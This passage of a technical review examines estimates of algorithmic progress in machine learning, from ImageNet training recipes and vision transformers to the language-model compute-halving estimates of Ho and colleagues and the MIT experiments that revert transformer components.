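| Original | 90 | 224 × 224 | 75.3% |
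| PyTorch library | 90 | 224 × 224 | 76.1% |
| New, short | 100 | 160 × 160 | 78.1% |
| New, medium | 300 | 224 × 224 | 79.8% |
| New, long | 600 | 224 × 224 | 80.4% |

Much of the new recipe makes memorization harder. It distorts the training images at random, blends pairs of them, and pastes pieces of one into another. The loss treats a blended image as showing both objects. The two longer versions also skip random layers during training. The recipe also uses a new optimizer and batches eight times larger than in 2015. Chance had little effect on the result, since 100 runs of the medium version with different random seeds all reached between 79.5% and 80.0% accuracy.

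The long version made almost seven times as many passes over the training data as the original, so some of its 5-point gain came from extra compute. The short version is better evidence for the recipe itself, because it beats the original by 2.8 points with a little over half the training compute. It uses less compute because its images are smaller and take about half the arithmetic each.

The long recipe added 1.7 points to the accuracy of an 18-layer residual network that had scored 69.8%, and 4.3 points to that of the PyTorch version of ResNet-50. The retrained ResNet-50 was also more accurate than a 152-layer network trained with an older recipe (80.4% against 78.3%), and needed about a third of the arithmetic per image. Comparing a new architecture with the published score of an old one in those years therefore meant partly comparing training recipes.

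Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, added improvements to a 200-layer residual network one at a time:

| Change | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 90 passes | 79.0% | |
| Smoother learning-rate schedule | 79.3% | +0.3 |
| 350 passes | 78.8% | −0.5 |
| Averaged weights | 79.1% | +0.3 |
| Label smoothing | 80.4% | +1.3 |
| Skipping random layers | 80.6% | +0.2 |
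| Random image distortions | 81.0% | +0.4 |
| Dropout | 80.7% | −0.3 |
| Smaller penalty on large weights | 82.2% | +1.5 |
| Two small changes to the architecture | 83.4% | +1.2 |

Better training therefore supplied 3.2 of the 4.4 points. The extra passes used more compute but at first lowered accuracy, because the network overfitted. They helped only once other techniques in the recipe discouraged memorization.

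The separate differences are as unreliable as those from either order in the Shapley example. Reducing the penalty on large weights gives the largest gain in the table, but it lowered accuracy by 0.8 points when Bello and colleagues tried it on a 200-layer network that had none of the other safeguards against memorization. The penalty also guards against memorization, so reducing it helps only when the network has plenty of other safeguards.

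They also resized their residual networks for different amounts of compute. These networks were about as accurate as EfficientNets and trained 1.7 to 2.7 times faster on Google's chips, even though EfficientNet held the record for the fewest operations.

### Vision transformers and the need for data

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google (2020), introduced the design that the vision transformers in Erdil and Besiroglu's table are based on. It cuts a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and feeds the lists to a nearly standard transformer as if they were words. A convolutional network has built into it that neighbouring pixels belong together and that an object looks the same wherever it is, whereas a vision transformer has to learn most of this from examples.

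Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained models of three sizes on image datasets of different sizes, including Google's JFT-300M. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them a little further) on ImageNet. The table shows their ImageNet accuracy.

| Pretraining data | Images | 86 million weights | 307 million | 632 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% | not tested |
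| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% | 85.1% |
| JFT-300M | 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% | 88.0% |

When trained on ImageNet alone, the larger vision transformer did worse than the smaller one, and residual networks beat both. The larger transformers showed their full advantage only when trained on the 303 million images of JFT-300M. In a separate test on subsets of JFT-300M, a small vision transformer did much worse than a 50-layer residual network with 9 million training images, but better with 90 million.

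How much compute the vision transformer saves depends on the comparison. The version with 307 million weights reached 87.8% after 680 core-days on Google's chips, when fine-tuned on larger images. BiT-L reached 87.5% after 9,900 core-days, about 15 times as many, but the two had different training recipes. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also pretrained vision transformers and residual networks on JFT-300M with similar settings. A vision transformer reached 87.1% with 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and a residual network reached 87.2% with 3.3 × 10²¹, about twice as many. Across five test datasets, the factor was between 2 and 4.

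The vision transformer's advantage disappears at a very small scale. Erdil and Besiroglu mention a 2022 experiment in which Andrej Karpathy revisited a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. Newer techniques cut its error rate by more than half without any more data or compute, but a miniature vision transformer with the same compute as the original network did worse than the original.

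Vision transformers' need for data was partly due to the training recipe. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) recounts how a vision transformer called DeiT soon cast doubt on the claim that such networks need enormous datasets. DeiT used a different training scheme and learned from a convolutional network's outputs. The version with 87 million weights reached 81.8% accuracy with ImageNet alone, about 4 points more than the comparable model in the table above.

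Wightman and colleagues then showed that the training recipe can easily determine which of two architectures performs better. They worked hard to find the best 300-pass recipes for ResNet-50 and for DeiT-S, a vision transformer with a similar number of weights.

| Network | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

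Each network outperforms the other when both are trained with its own recipe, so using the same recipe for both does not make the comparison fair. When each is trained with its best recipe, the transformer is ahead by half a point.

### Convolutional networks at equal compute

By 2022, transformers had replaced convolutional networks at the top of many vision benchmarks, and most researchers credited attention. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*. Without adding attention, they changed a ResNet-50 step by step to resemble Swin, a leading vision transformer that limits attention to small windows of the image.

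| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older recipe | 76.1% |
| Vision-transformer recipe, 300 passes | 78.8% |
| Layers redistributed, picture cut into patches at the input | 79.5% |
| Separate filter for each channel, wider layers | 80.5% |
| Blocks that widen in the middle, filters of 7 × 7 instead of 3 × 3 | 80.6% |
| One nonlinear function per block | 81.3% |
| Fewer normalization layers, with layer normalization | 81.5% |
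| Separate layers for shrinking the picture | 82.0% |

The Swin model of the same size scored 81.3%. Of the 5.9 points that ResNet-50 gained, 2.7 came from the training recipe and 3.2 from changes to the architecture, most of them tiny. Attention was therefore not necessary for this level of accuracy, although the ideas came from the transformer. Researchers had already tried each change separately in convolutional networks, but nobody had combined them.

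Liu and colleagues called the result ConvNeXt, and it performed about as well as Swin when they scaled it up. After pretraining on 14 million images, the large ConvNeXt scored 87.5% and the large Swin 87.3%, with nearly the same amount of arithmetic per image. The largest ConvNeXt reached 87.8%.

That left open whether transformers would pull ahead with billions of images. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained normalizer-free convolutional networks on JFT-4B, a Google collection of about 4 billion labelled images, using between 400 and 110,000 core-hours on TPU-v4 chips. The loss followed a smooth scaling law as compute increased, as it does for language models. They compared the fine-tuned networks with published vision transformers trained on a similar collection of 3 billion images, and estimated how long the transformers would take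 to train on the same chips.

| Network | Type | Pretraining core-hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

A different way of fine-tuning raised the convolutional network to 90.4%. The best result for this family without extra data was 86.8%, so pretraining added more than 3 points, while the choice between convolution and attention made almost no difference. The comparison somewhat favors the convolutional networks, because Smith and colleagues optimized them for TPU-v4 chips and they run less well on others. Even so, the transformer's 2- to 4-fold advantage from 2020 has disappeared. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had compared their transformer with a modified version of the 2015 residual network, which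 was a weak baseline by then.

Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, by which they mean one that is expressive enough and has stable gradients. Plain networks with 100 layers don't meet that condition, and the normalizer-free networks meet it only because of residual connections and six years of research on normalization. The result shows that two good architectures can be interchangeable, but not that AlexNet could have reached 90% with more compute.

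Combining convolution and attention may still bring a further gain. *CoAtNet* (2021) reports such a network that almost matched the best normalizer-free network of the time (89.2%) in half the training time. Its largest version reached 90.88% after pretraining on 3 billion images.

Recent work on photographs mostly confirms that good architectures reach similar accuracy. *ViT³* (2025) lists networks that need roughly 7 to 11 billion operations per image, including convolutional networks, transformers, and recurrent designs such as Mamba. Their ImageNet accuracies range from 83.1% to 85.0%. *ViT-5* (2026) updates the vision transformer's components and reaches 86.0% with ImageNet alone, compared with 85.4% for earlier vision transformers and 85.5% for convolutional networks of similar size. Both ranges are smaller than the 5 points ResNet-50 gained from a new training recipe.

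*nnFoundation* (September 2026) describes convolutional networks and transformers pretrained on three-dimensional medical scans by filling in hidden parts, starting with 630,000 scans. Larger transformers did substantially better than smaller ones, but larger convolutional networks showed no consistent improvement, so the team released a large transformer and a small convolutional network. Convolution was better suited to local detail, and attention to judgements about a whole scan. The transformer's advantage may therefore still grow with scale for some kinds of images and training, although Smith and colleagues found no sign of this with labelled photographs.

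## Language models from 2012 to 2023: the eight-month halving estimate

Erdil and Besiroglu later applied their method to text as part of a larger team. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula to published results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. Over nine years, that pace would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000.

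### The data

To compare models over such a long period, Ho and colleagues needed tests that researchers had kept using. They chose WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and the older Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text. From 226 papers they gathered about 410 models with a reported perplexity. The fit also required each model's publication date, number of weights and training dataset size, and about 231 models had all of these. The main analysis used at most three models per paper so that papers with many variants wouldn't dominate.

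Unlike the ImageNet networks, these models didn't all train on the same data. About 85% had trained on a benchmark's training text, and roughly one in eight had also trained on its test text, which inflates their scores. When Ho and colleagues kept only the 85%, their estimate barely changed.

### A scaling law with a calendar in it

The starting point was a scaling law that researchers at DeepMind published in 2022:

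L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is again the loss that no amount of scaling removes. The second term is the extra loss from too small a model, and the third is from too little data.

Ho and colleagues replaced *N* and *D* with "effective" quantities that grow with the calendar year *Y*, counted from a reference year *Y*₀:

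N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀))

If *b* is 0.7, effective data doubles every year. A model trained on a billion tokens with the methods of 2020 then does as well as one trained on two billion with the methods of 2019. Putting these quantities into the scaling law gives

L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−αa(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−βb(Y − Y₀))

The fit gives the exponents α and β and the yearly improvements αa and βb. Dividing each improvement by its exponent yields *a* and *b*. Since training compute is about 6*ND*, effective compute grows at the rate *a* + *b*, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(*a* + *b*) years.

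In the preferred version of the formula, Ho and colleagues set *E* to zero because their data weren't enough to estimate it reliably. They estimated α at 0.083, β at 0.030, αa at −0.001 and βb at 0.038. So *a* is about −0.01 and *b* about 1.27, and the halving time is 0.693/1.26 years, or 6.6 months. Refitting the formula to random resamples of the data gave a median of 6.1 months.

The loss itself improves much more slowly than this suggests. Better methods shrink the data term by less than 4% a year, but with an exponent β of 0.030, getting the same reduction from more data would take 3.5 times as many tokens. Because the estimated saving depends on the ratio of two small numbers, a modest error in β changes it a lot. If β were 0.06, the same improvement would be worth only 1.9 times as many tokens.

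The fit also attributes nearly all the progress to better use of data and almost none to better use of weights. That split is unreliable. Anson Ho, one of the study's two lead authors, writes in the essay for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the split, while the total for compute stayed fairly stable.

The team tried about 90 versions of the formula to see how much the choice mattered. They tested each by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. Combining the estimates from different formulas gave a median halving time of 7.5 months, which the team rounded to eight.

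### From months to a factor of 22,000

A halving time of *h* months means that the compute needed falls by a factof 2^(12/*h*) each year, which is 2.8 for a halving time of eight months. The 22,000-fold total uses the unrounded halving time of 7.5 months and covers 2014 to 2023, starting from the earliest model with known training compute. Those 108 months contain 14.4 halvings, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a later paper that reports experiments meant to explain the figure, gives the period as 2012 to 2023, but eleven years at this pace would give about 200,000.

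Compounding turns an uncertain halving time into an enormously uncertain total:

| Halving time | Factor per year | Total over nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 64 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 3 million |
| 7.5 months | 3.0 | 22,000 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 12,000 |
| 14 months | 1.8 | 210 |
| 22 months | 1.5 | 30 |

The published 90% interval runs from about 2 to 22 months, so it covers the whole table.

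The dataset doesn't directly show a saving of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold. Ho and colleagues point out that this is partly because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with vast amounts of compute. They also tried a simpler method, measuring how quickly training compute fell among models with about the same perplexity. This compute halved every 11.7 months at the perplexity of Megatron-LM, a large transformer from Nvidia, and every 16.6 months at that of ALiBi, a later transformer. Over nine years, those rates would give total savings of about 600-fold and 90-fold. Each rate is based on only a handful of models, though, and the March 2024 preprint's estimates ranged from 5.9 to 14.9 months depending on the target model.

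Like the vision formula, this one assumes that better algorithms bring the same proportional benefit at every scale. Ho and colleagues warn that this is probably wrong, and that a very small model shouldn't be expected to match a very large one even if it is trained with every modern method. They can't settle the question with their data. One alternative formula gave transformers different exponents from other networks, so that the transformer's advantage could change with scale. It predicted the models left out of the fit slightly better than the preferred formula, with a mean squared error of 0.044 against 0.047.

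### Compute contributed more

While algorithms improved by a factor of 22,000, the compute used in large training runs grew about a million-fold, according to the estimates that Ho and colleagues used. Together, these gains multiplied effective compute by about 22 billion. Measured in doublings, compute accounted for a little under 60% of that growth, with about 20 doublings to the algorithms' 14.

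The team also used Shapley values, as in the vision study, to divide the predicted drop in perplexity between particular pairs of models:

| From | To | Bigger models | More data | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 17% | 40% | 44% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Gopher, 2021 | 69% | 18% | 14% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2, 2019 | 57% | 38% | 5% |
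| Transformer, 2018 | Gopher, 2021 | 62% | 25% | 13% |

Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the progress to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms, with a smaller share for algorithms in the later pairs. They think this share fell because companies began to increase compute much faster around the start of 2018. When they let the rate of algorithmic progress change at that point, it was slightly faster afterwards, but their data were too noisy to detect a moderate change in either direction.

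### The transformer's part

To measure the transformer's contribution, Ho and colleagues added a factor to their formula to lower the loss of every transformer by the same percentage. The dataset had 103 transformers and 127 other models. The best fit put the reduction at 5.4%. By their scaling law, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOPs would need 9.6 times the compute (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5) to reach the same loss without the transformer. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 9.6 is 23% of the 22,000-fold total, or about two years of progress.

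At 10²² FLOPs, the gain was 8.4, so it hardly depends on scale in this model. That result mostly reflects the formula, because a fixed percentage reduction limits how much the gain can grow. The paper also didn't control for the length of text a language model could use, and transformers do best with long texts. Hernandez and Brown had found a much larger reduction in compute for translation, where a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 recurrent system with 61 times less compute, but their figure includes three years of other improvements.

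These data don't show how fast language models would have improved without the transformer. When Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to the 127 non-transformer models alone, the interval for the halving time ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months, so the fit doesn't show whether those models were getting more efficient.

The other advance they assessed separately was the 2022 scaling law, which showed that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. DeepMind demonstrated the better balance with a model called Chinchilla. The preprint estimated that this correction reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights. The published version lowered those figures to 1.25 and 1.6. At an eight-month halving time, the lower figures equal about three to five months of progress, whereas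 Epoch AI's summary of the preprint had given 8 to 16 months.

### Why the interval widened

The preprint's abstract gave an interval of 5 to 14 months, and the published abstract gives 2 to 22. The main reason is that the two abstracts describe different estimates. The first interval came from the preferred formula alone, while the second combines several formulas and so includes the uncertainty about which one is right. It is also a 90% interval, whereas the first was a 95% one. These are the 95% intervals for both versions:

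| Estimate | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Several formulas combined | 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (0.9 to 24.6) |

Both estimates became less certain, and Ho and colleagues explain why in an appendix. They rechecked the dataset, corrected errors, and changed how they combined formulas. The preprint had pooled the ten best-performing fits, which could include several near-copies of one formula, while the published version takes one fit from each formula.

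Recent publications still use the narrower interval. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) bases part of its calculations on a halving time of 8.4 months, with a range of 4.5 to 14.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for improvements of roughly 2 to 6 times a year. That range is close to the preprint's and leaves out most of the published one.

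### Better algorithms or bigger budgets?

Even the wider interval is based on the assumption that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption can bias the estimate in either direction, because laboratories choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their methods are.

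Suppose one laboratory trains on ten times as much text as another in the same year and gets a lower loss, partly because its methods are better. The formula has no term for differences in methods between laboratories in the same year, so the fit attributes the whole improvement to data and overestimates the effect of data. Because datasets also grew over the years, the fit then attributes too much of the historical improvement to data and underestimates the rate of algorithmic progress. If the laboratory with better methods instead uses less text because it is already ahead, the fit underestimates the effect of data and overestimates the rate of algorithmic progress.

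Whitfill proved, under mild assumptions, that the direction of the error depends on the correlation between dataset size and quality of methods. He then simulated the size of the error, using the real dataset sizes and dates and a true growth rate of 45% a year. The fitted rate was 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much laboratories differ, which he had to assume.

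Developers may differ a lot in how much compute they need to reach the same capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that the amount varies by a factor of up to 61. It estimates that algorithmic improvements shared by all developers reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.5 over the whole period it studied.

Whitfill can't say for certain which correlation is real, but he offers evidence that the estimate is too high. In experiments that changed the amount of data and kept the methods fixed, β was about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in the preprint's fit. Dividing the same yearly improvement by 0.37 instead of 0.04 makes the growth rate about nine times lower. The halving time would then be around six years, and the total gain over nine years would fall from 22,000-fold to about threefold.

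Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the two exponents aren't really comparable. The experimental one comes from a formula that includes *E*, so it describes only the loss due to a shortage of data. Ho and colleagues set *E* to zero, so their exponents have to describe the whole loss, even though most of it would remain however much data was added. If a model's loss is 3 and a shortage of data accounts for 0.5 of it, doubling the data with an exponent of 0.37 removes 0.11, or just under 4% of the total. A single power law for the whole loss would need an exponent of about 0.055 to give the same reduction. Much of the ninefold gap could therefore exist without any selection bias.

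Ho and colleagues doubt that leaving out *E* matters, because they got similar exponents when they included it. But that fit put *E* at almost exactly zero for WikiText-103, so it barely tested whether the omission matters. Their preferred explanation is that most of their models fall within a range of compute where the competing scaling laws have similar slopes. Whichever explanation is right, a ninefold overstatement looks too pessimistic, though a two- or threefold error in the growth rate is easy to believe.

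### Better data counts as better algorithms

Any improvement in the quality of training text also counts as algorithmic progress in this study, because the formula accounts for the amount of data but not its quality. In one comparison that Ho and colleagues cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a model with 1.3 billion weights, without increasing the total amount, lowered its perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. By the paper's estimate, a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this change was equivalent to more than three and a half years of progress. This is an extreme case, because WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles.

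Longer contexts are another hidden contributor. A model predicts the next token better when it can use more of the preceding text, and developers kept increasing the amount it could use. Ho and colleagues calculate from published measurements that longer contexts reduced loss each year by 10–60% as much as the algorithmic progress they estimate.

The estimate also depends on how the data is counted. Some early models went through the same text hundreds of times, but the main estimate counts each text once. When the team counted every pass in full, the median halving time dropped to 3.0 months, or to 1.7 months if they assumed a single pass wherever a paper didn't give the number. They had good reason to reject both versions, because a model learns less each time it repeats the same text.

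### Ten times a year, give or take

By February 2026, Anson Ho had a higher estimate. In the Epoch AI essay, he guessed a tenfold gain a year (range 2 to 50), which corresponds to a halving time of 3.6 months (range about 2 to 12). Unlike the 2024 study, his guess includes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering.

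Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) produced one of the estimates behind it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using a method that avoids part of Whitfill's objection. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then measured the value of extra compute only within families of models that share a recipe, so that better methods couldn't explain the larger models' advantage. If capability is *k* · ln(compute) + *q*, *k* can be estimated from these families, and the yearly rise in *q* measures improvement in methods. On average, *k* was 0.168 and *q* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

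Only three model families, all from Meta, had enough data for an estimate. The estimates were 5 and 4 times a year for the first two versions of LLaMA, but 20 times a year for LLaMA 3.1. Ho, Denain and colleagues couldn't explain the difference, and their overall range is 1 to 50 times a year.

A simpler check in the essay compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and the much later gpt-oss-20b. They took about the same compute to train, but the newer one does far better on the knowledge test MMLU. This implies an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year.

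Ho gives several reasons for the wide range. Developers often don't publish their training compute, and they publish almost nothing about compute for post-training. Early reasoning models seem to have brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests, but nobody outside the companies can work out a trend. Benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so few cover a long period. A trend estimated from so few models can also be absurdly steep. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

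He also accepts that the 2024 study was wrong to treat all laboratories as equally good, and calls Whitfill's criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still believes the rate is several-fold a year, because quite different methods point to it.

The guess of 10 times a year describes recent progress, so it can't replace the eight-month figure for 2012 to 2023. Over nine years, that rate would amount to a billion-fold saving in compute. Ho thinks progress may have sped up when post-training became important, but he isn't sure how fast it was before then.

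## Reverting components one at a time: the MIT experiments on language models

Ho and colleagues inferred their 22,000-fold saving from published results, so they couldn't say which inventions had produced it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues at MIT put old components back into a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. The components accounted for very little of the saving. Most of it appeared only when they compared the transformer with an LSTM and extended the trend to much larger training runs.

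### Three designs

Two of the designs are transformers. The "modern" one has the components that most language models now use, and the "retro" one goes back to something close to the 2017 recipe in four respects:

| Component | Modern | Retro |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear function in the feed-forward layer | SwiGLU | GeLU |
| Normalization | RMSNorm, at the start of each branch | Layer normalization, after each addition |
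| Word order | Rotary encoding | Sines and cosines |
| Learning rate | Falls along a cosine curve | Falls with the square root of the step number |

The third design is a one-layer LSTM based on a strong recipe from 2017, just before the transformer became dominant. Gundlach and colleagues trained all three designs on the same web text, with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), in pieces of 128 tokens. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million weights and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 20.5 million, which is tiny by current standards. For each design, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes and fitted a curve to predict the best rate for other sizes. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips.

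### Small gains that don't multiply

The team ran the one-at-a-time tests on a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. A loss of 5.3 is a perplexity of about 200, so models at this level are still very bad at predicting text.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing at the start of each branch instead of after the addition | 1.87 |
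| AdamW instead of gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding instead of sines and cosines | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Best learning-rate schedule instead of the worst | under 1.05 |
| AdamW instead of Adam | about 1 |

Adam and AdamW are optimizers that adapt the size of the step to each weight.

No single change saves even half the compute. The largest gain comes from moving normalization off the shortcut, which changes the residual path as much as the normalization. The experiments never removed normalization or the residual connections entirely, so the table doesn't show how much either invention contributes to a language model. It also counts only arithmetic, so it leaves out the improvements in training stability that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to RMSNorm and better learning-rate schedules.

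Together, the changes saved less compute than the product of their separate gains. Researchers usually assume that such gains multiply, so that if one change halves the compute and another cuts it to a third, the two together should cut it to a sixth. The gains from the four changes that separate the retro transformer from the modern one multiply to 3.55, but the measured gain was only 1.33. Between the LSTM and the modern transformer, the product is 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

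The size of the first shortfall is uncertain. The gain of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. When the team compared individual training runs instead, the modern transformer's gain over the retro one was 2.7, not far below the prediction. Its gain over the LSTM was 5.9, so the prediction for the LSTM was too high by both methods.

This is probably because the old component has to work inside a design tuned around its replacement. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T. Adam, for example, helps transformers, but the best LSTMs used other optimizers, so the size of Adam's gain depends on the network it trains. Multiplying gains from separate papers will therefore overestimate the total.

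Three other kinds of improvement were too hard to test on such small models, so the team took rough figures from other studies: 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers. Even if all these gains multiply, the total is 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 76. The 22,000-fold estimate is about 290 times larger.

### Why the LSTM falls further behind

The transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM was larger at lower losses. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times less to reach 4.4. At the amounts of compute people used in 2017, the projected advantage is about 77 times.

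Gundlach and colleagues fitted the scaling law L = E + aC^(−α) to each design, with the irreducible loss *E* fixed at 1.9:

| Design | Coefficient | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, and the LSTM's is clearly lower. Unequal exponents are enough to make the gain grow. Suppose the old design has coefficient *a* and exponent α, and the new design has *b* and β. If the old design trains with compute *C*, the new one reaches the same loss with an amount *C*_new that satisfies

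b · C_new^(−β) = a · C^(−α)

Solving this gives *C*_new = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β). The gain is *C* divided by *C*_new:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the power of *C* is zero and the gain is constant. If β is larger than α, the gain grows without limit as *C* increases. Here *C* is the old design's compute. In terms of the new design's compute, the gain is (a/b)^(1/α) · C_new^(β/α − 1). This form is more convenient for calculating how much compute an LSTM would need to match a particular transformer.

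For the LSTM and the retro transformer, β/α − 1 is 0.089/0.067 − 1, or about 0.33. Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.1. The rounded fits give these values:

| Retro transformer's compute | Gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOPs | 6.5 |
| 10¹⁶ | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 62 |
| 10²⁰ | 280 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 1,400 |

If the two lines are extended to less compute, they cross at about 3 × 10¹² FLOPs, and below that the LSTM should do better. The team tested nothing that small, but the prediction fits with Karpathy's experiment, in which a miniature vision transformer performed worse than the 1989 digit reader.

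Earlier work had suggested that the most valuable advances depend on scale. In a study described in Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*, Jack Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago reviewed the literature, ran some small tests, and concluded that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues added an estimate of how fast the gain grows with scale.

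### The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction

The other scale-dependent change in the study is the corrected balance between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into the model. As Gundlach and colleagues convert it, their advice was

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ · C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ · C^0.27

so that ten times the compute buys a model 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times the text. DeepMind's 2022 scaling law, with its fitted constants filled in, implies a different split:

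L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

If someone makes the model 1% larger and the dataset 1% smaller, the compute stays the same. The second term falls by 0.34% of its value and the third rises by 0.28% of its value. The best split is where these two changes cancel. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, about the size of a large training run in 2023 by the study's trend line, the two rules give very different models:

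| Advice | Weights | Tokens | Loss from model size | Loss from lack of data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.09 | 0.43 | 2.22 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 373 billion | 0.19 | 0.24 | 2.12 |

Kaplan's split produces a huge model trained on less than one token per weight. A well-balanced model would reach the same loss, 2.22, with 3.7 times less compute.

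By the same formula, the two rules are almost equally good at around 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The correction gives a gain of only about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOPs, but would give about 18× at 10²⁴. Researchers who checked the advice with small experiments would therefore have found nothing wrong with it.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reproduced the disagreement with transformers of only two layers. It traces the disagreement to whether researchers count the embedding weights, which turn each token into its first list of numbers. These weights are a large share of the total in a small model, so leaving them out distorts the trend across sizes.

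This gain of 3.7 is calculated rather than measured, and the calculation assumes that DeepMind's fitted formula is correct and that laboratories would otherwise have followed Kaplan's rule exactly. Ho and colleagues, using a different calculation, estimated the same correction at only 1.6, even for PaLM, which is far larger than either model in the table.

### How the total reaches 3,360

To estimate progress up to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues multiply three gains in compute efficiency at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. Switching from LSTMs to a transformer that follows Kaplan's advice gives a factor of 352. Chinchilla's better balance between model size and training data gives another 3.7. All the scale-invariant changes combined give 2.6, close to the product of 1.33, measured for the modern components, and 2 for mixture-of-experts. The total gain is about 3,360 after rounding.

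Measured in doublings, the total breaks down as follows:

| Step | Gain | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Kaplan-style transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Scale-invariant changes | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

The first share is ln 352 / ln 3,360, or 5.86/8.12. The two scale-dependent steps together make up 88% of the total.

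A 3,360-fold gain over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 is a factor of 2.1 a year, which halves the compute needed about every 11 months. This total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, possibly because it leaves out better data and tokenizers. If the rough figures of 3 and 1.6 also hold at large scale, the total rises to about 16,000. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, however, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from algorithms at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years. The decade's research therefore helped people who trained small models much less than it helped companies with large budgets.

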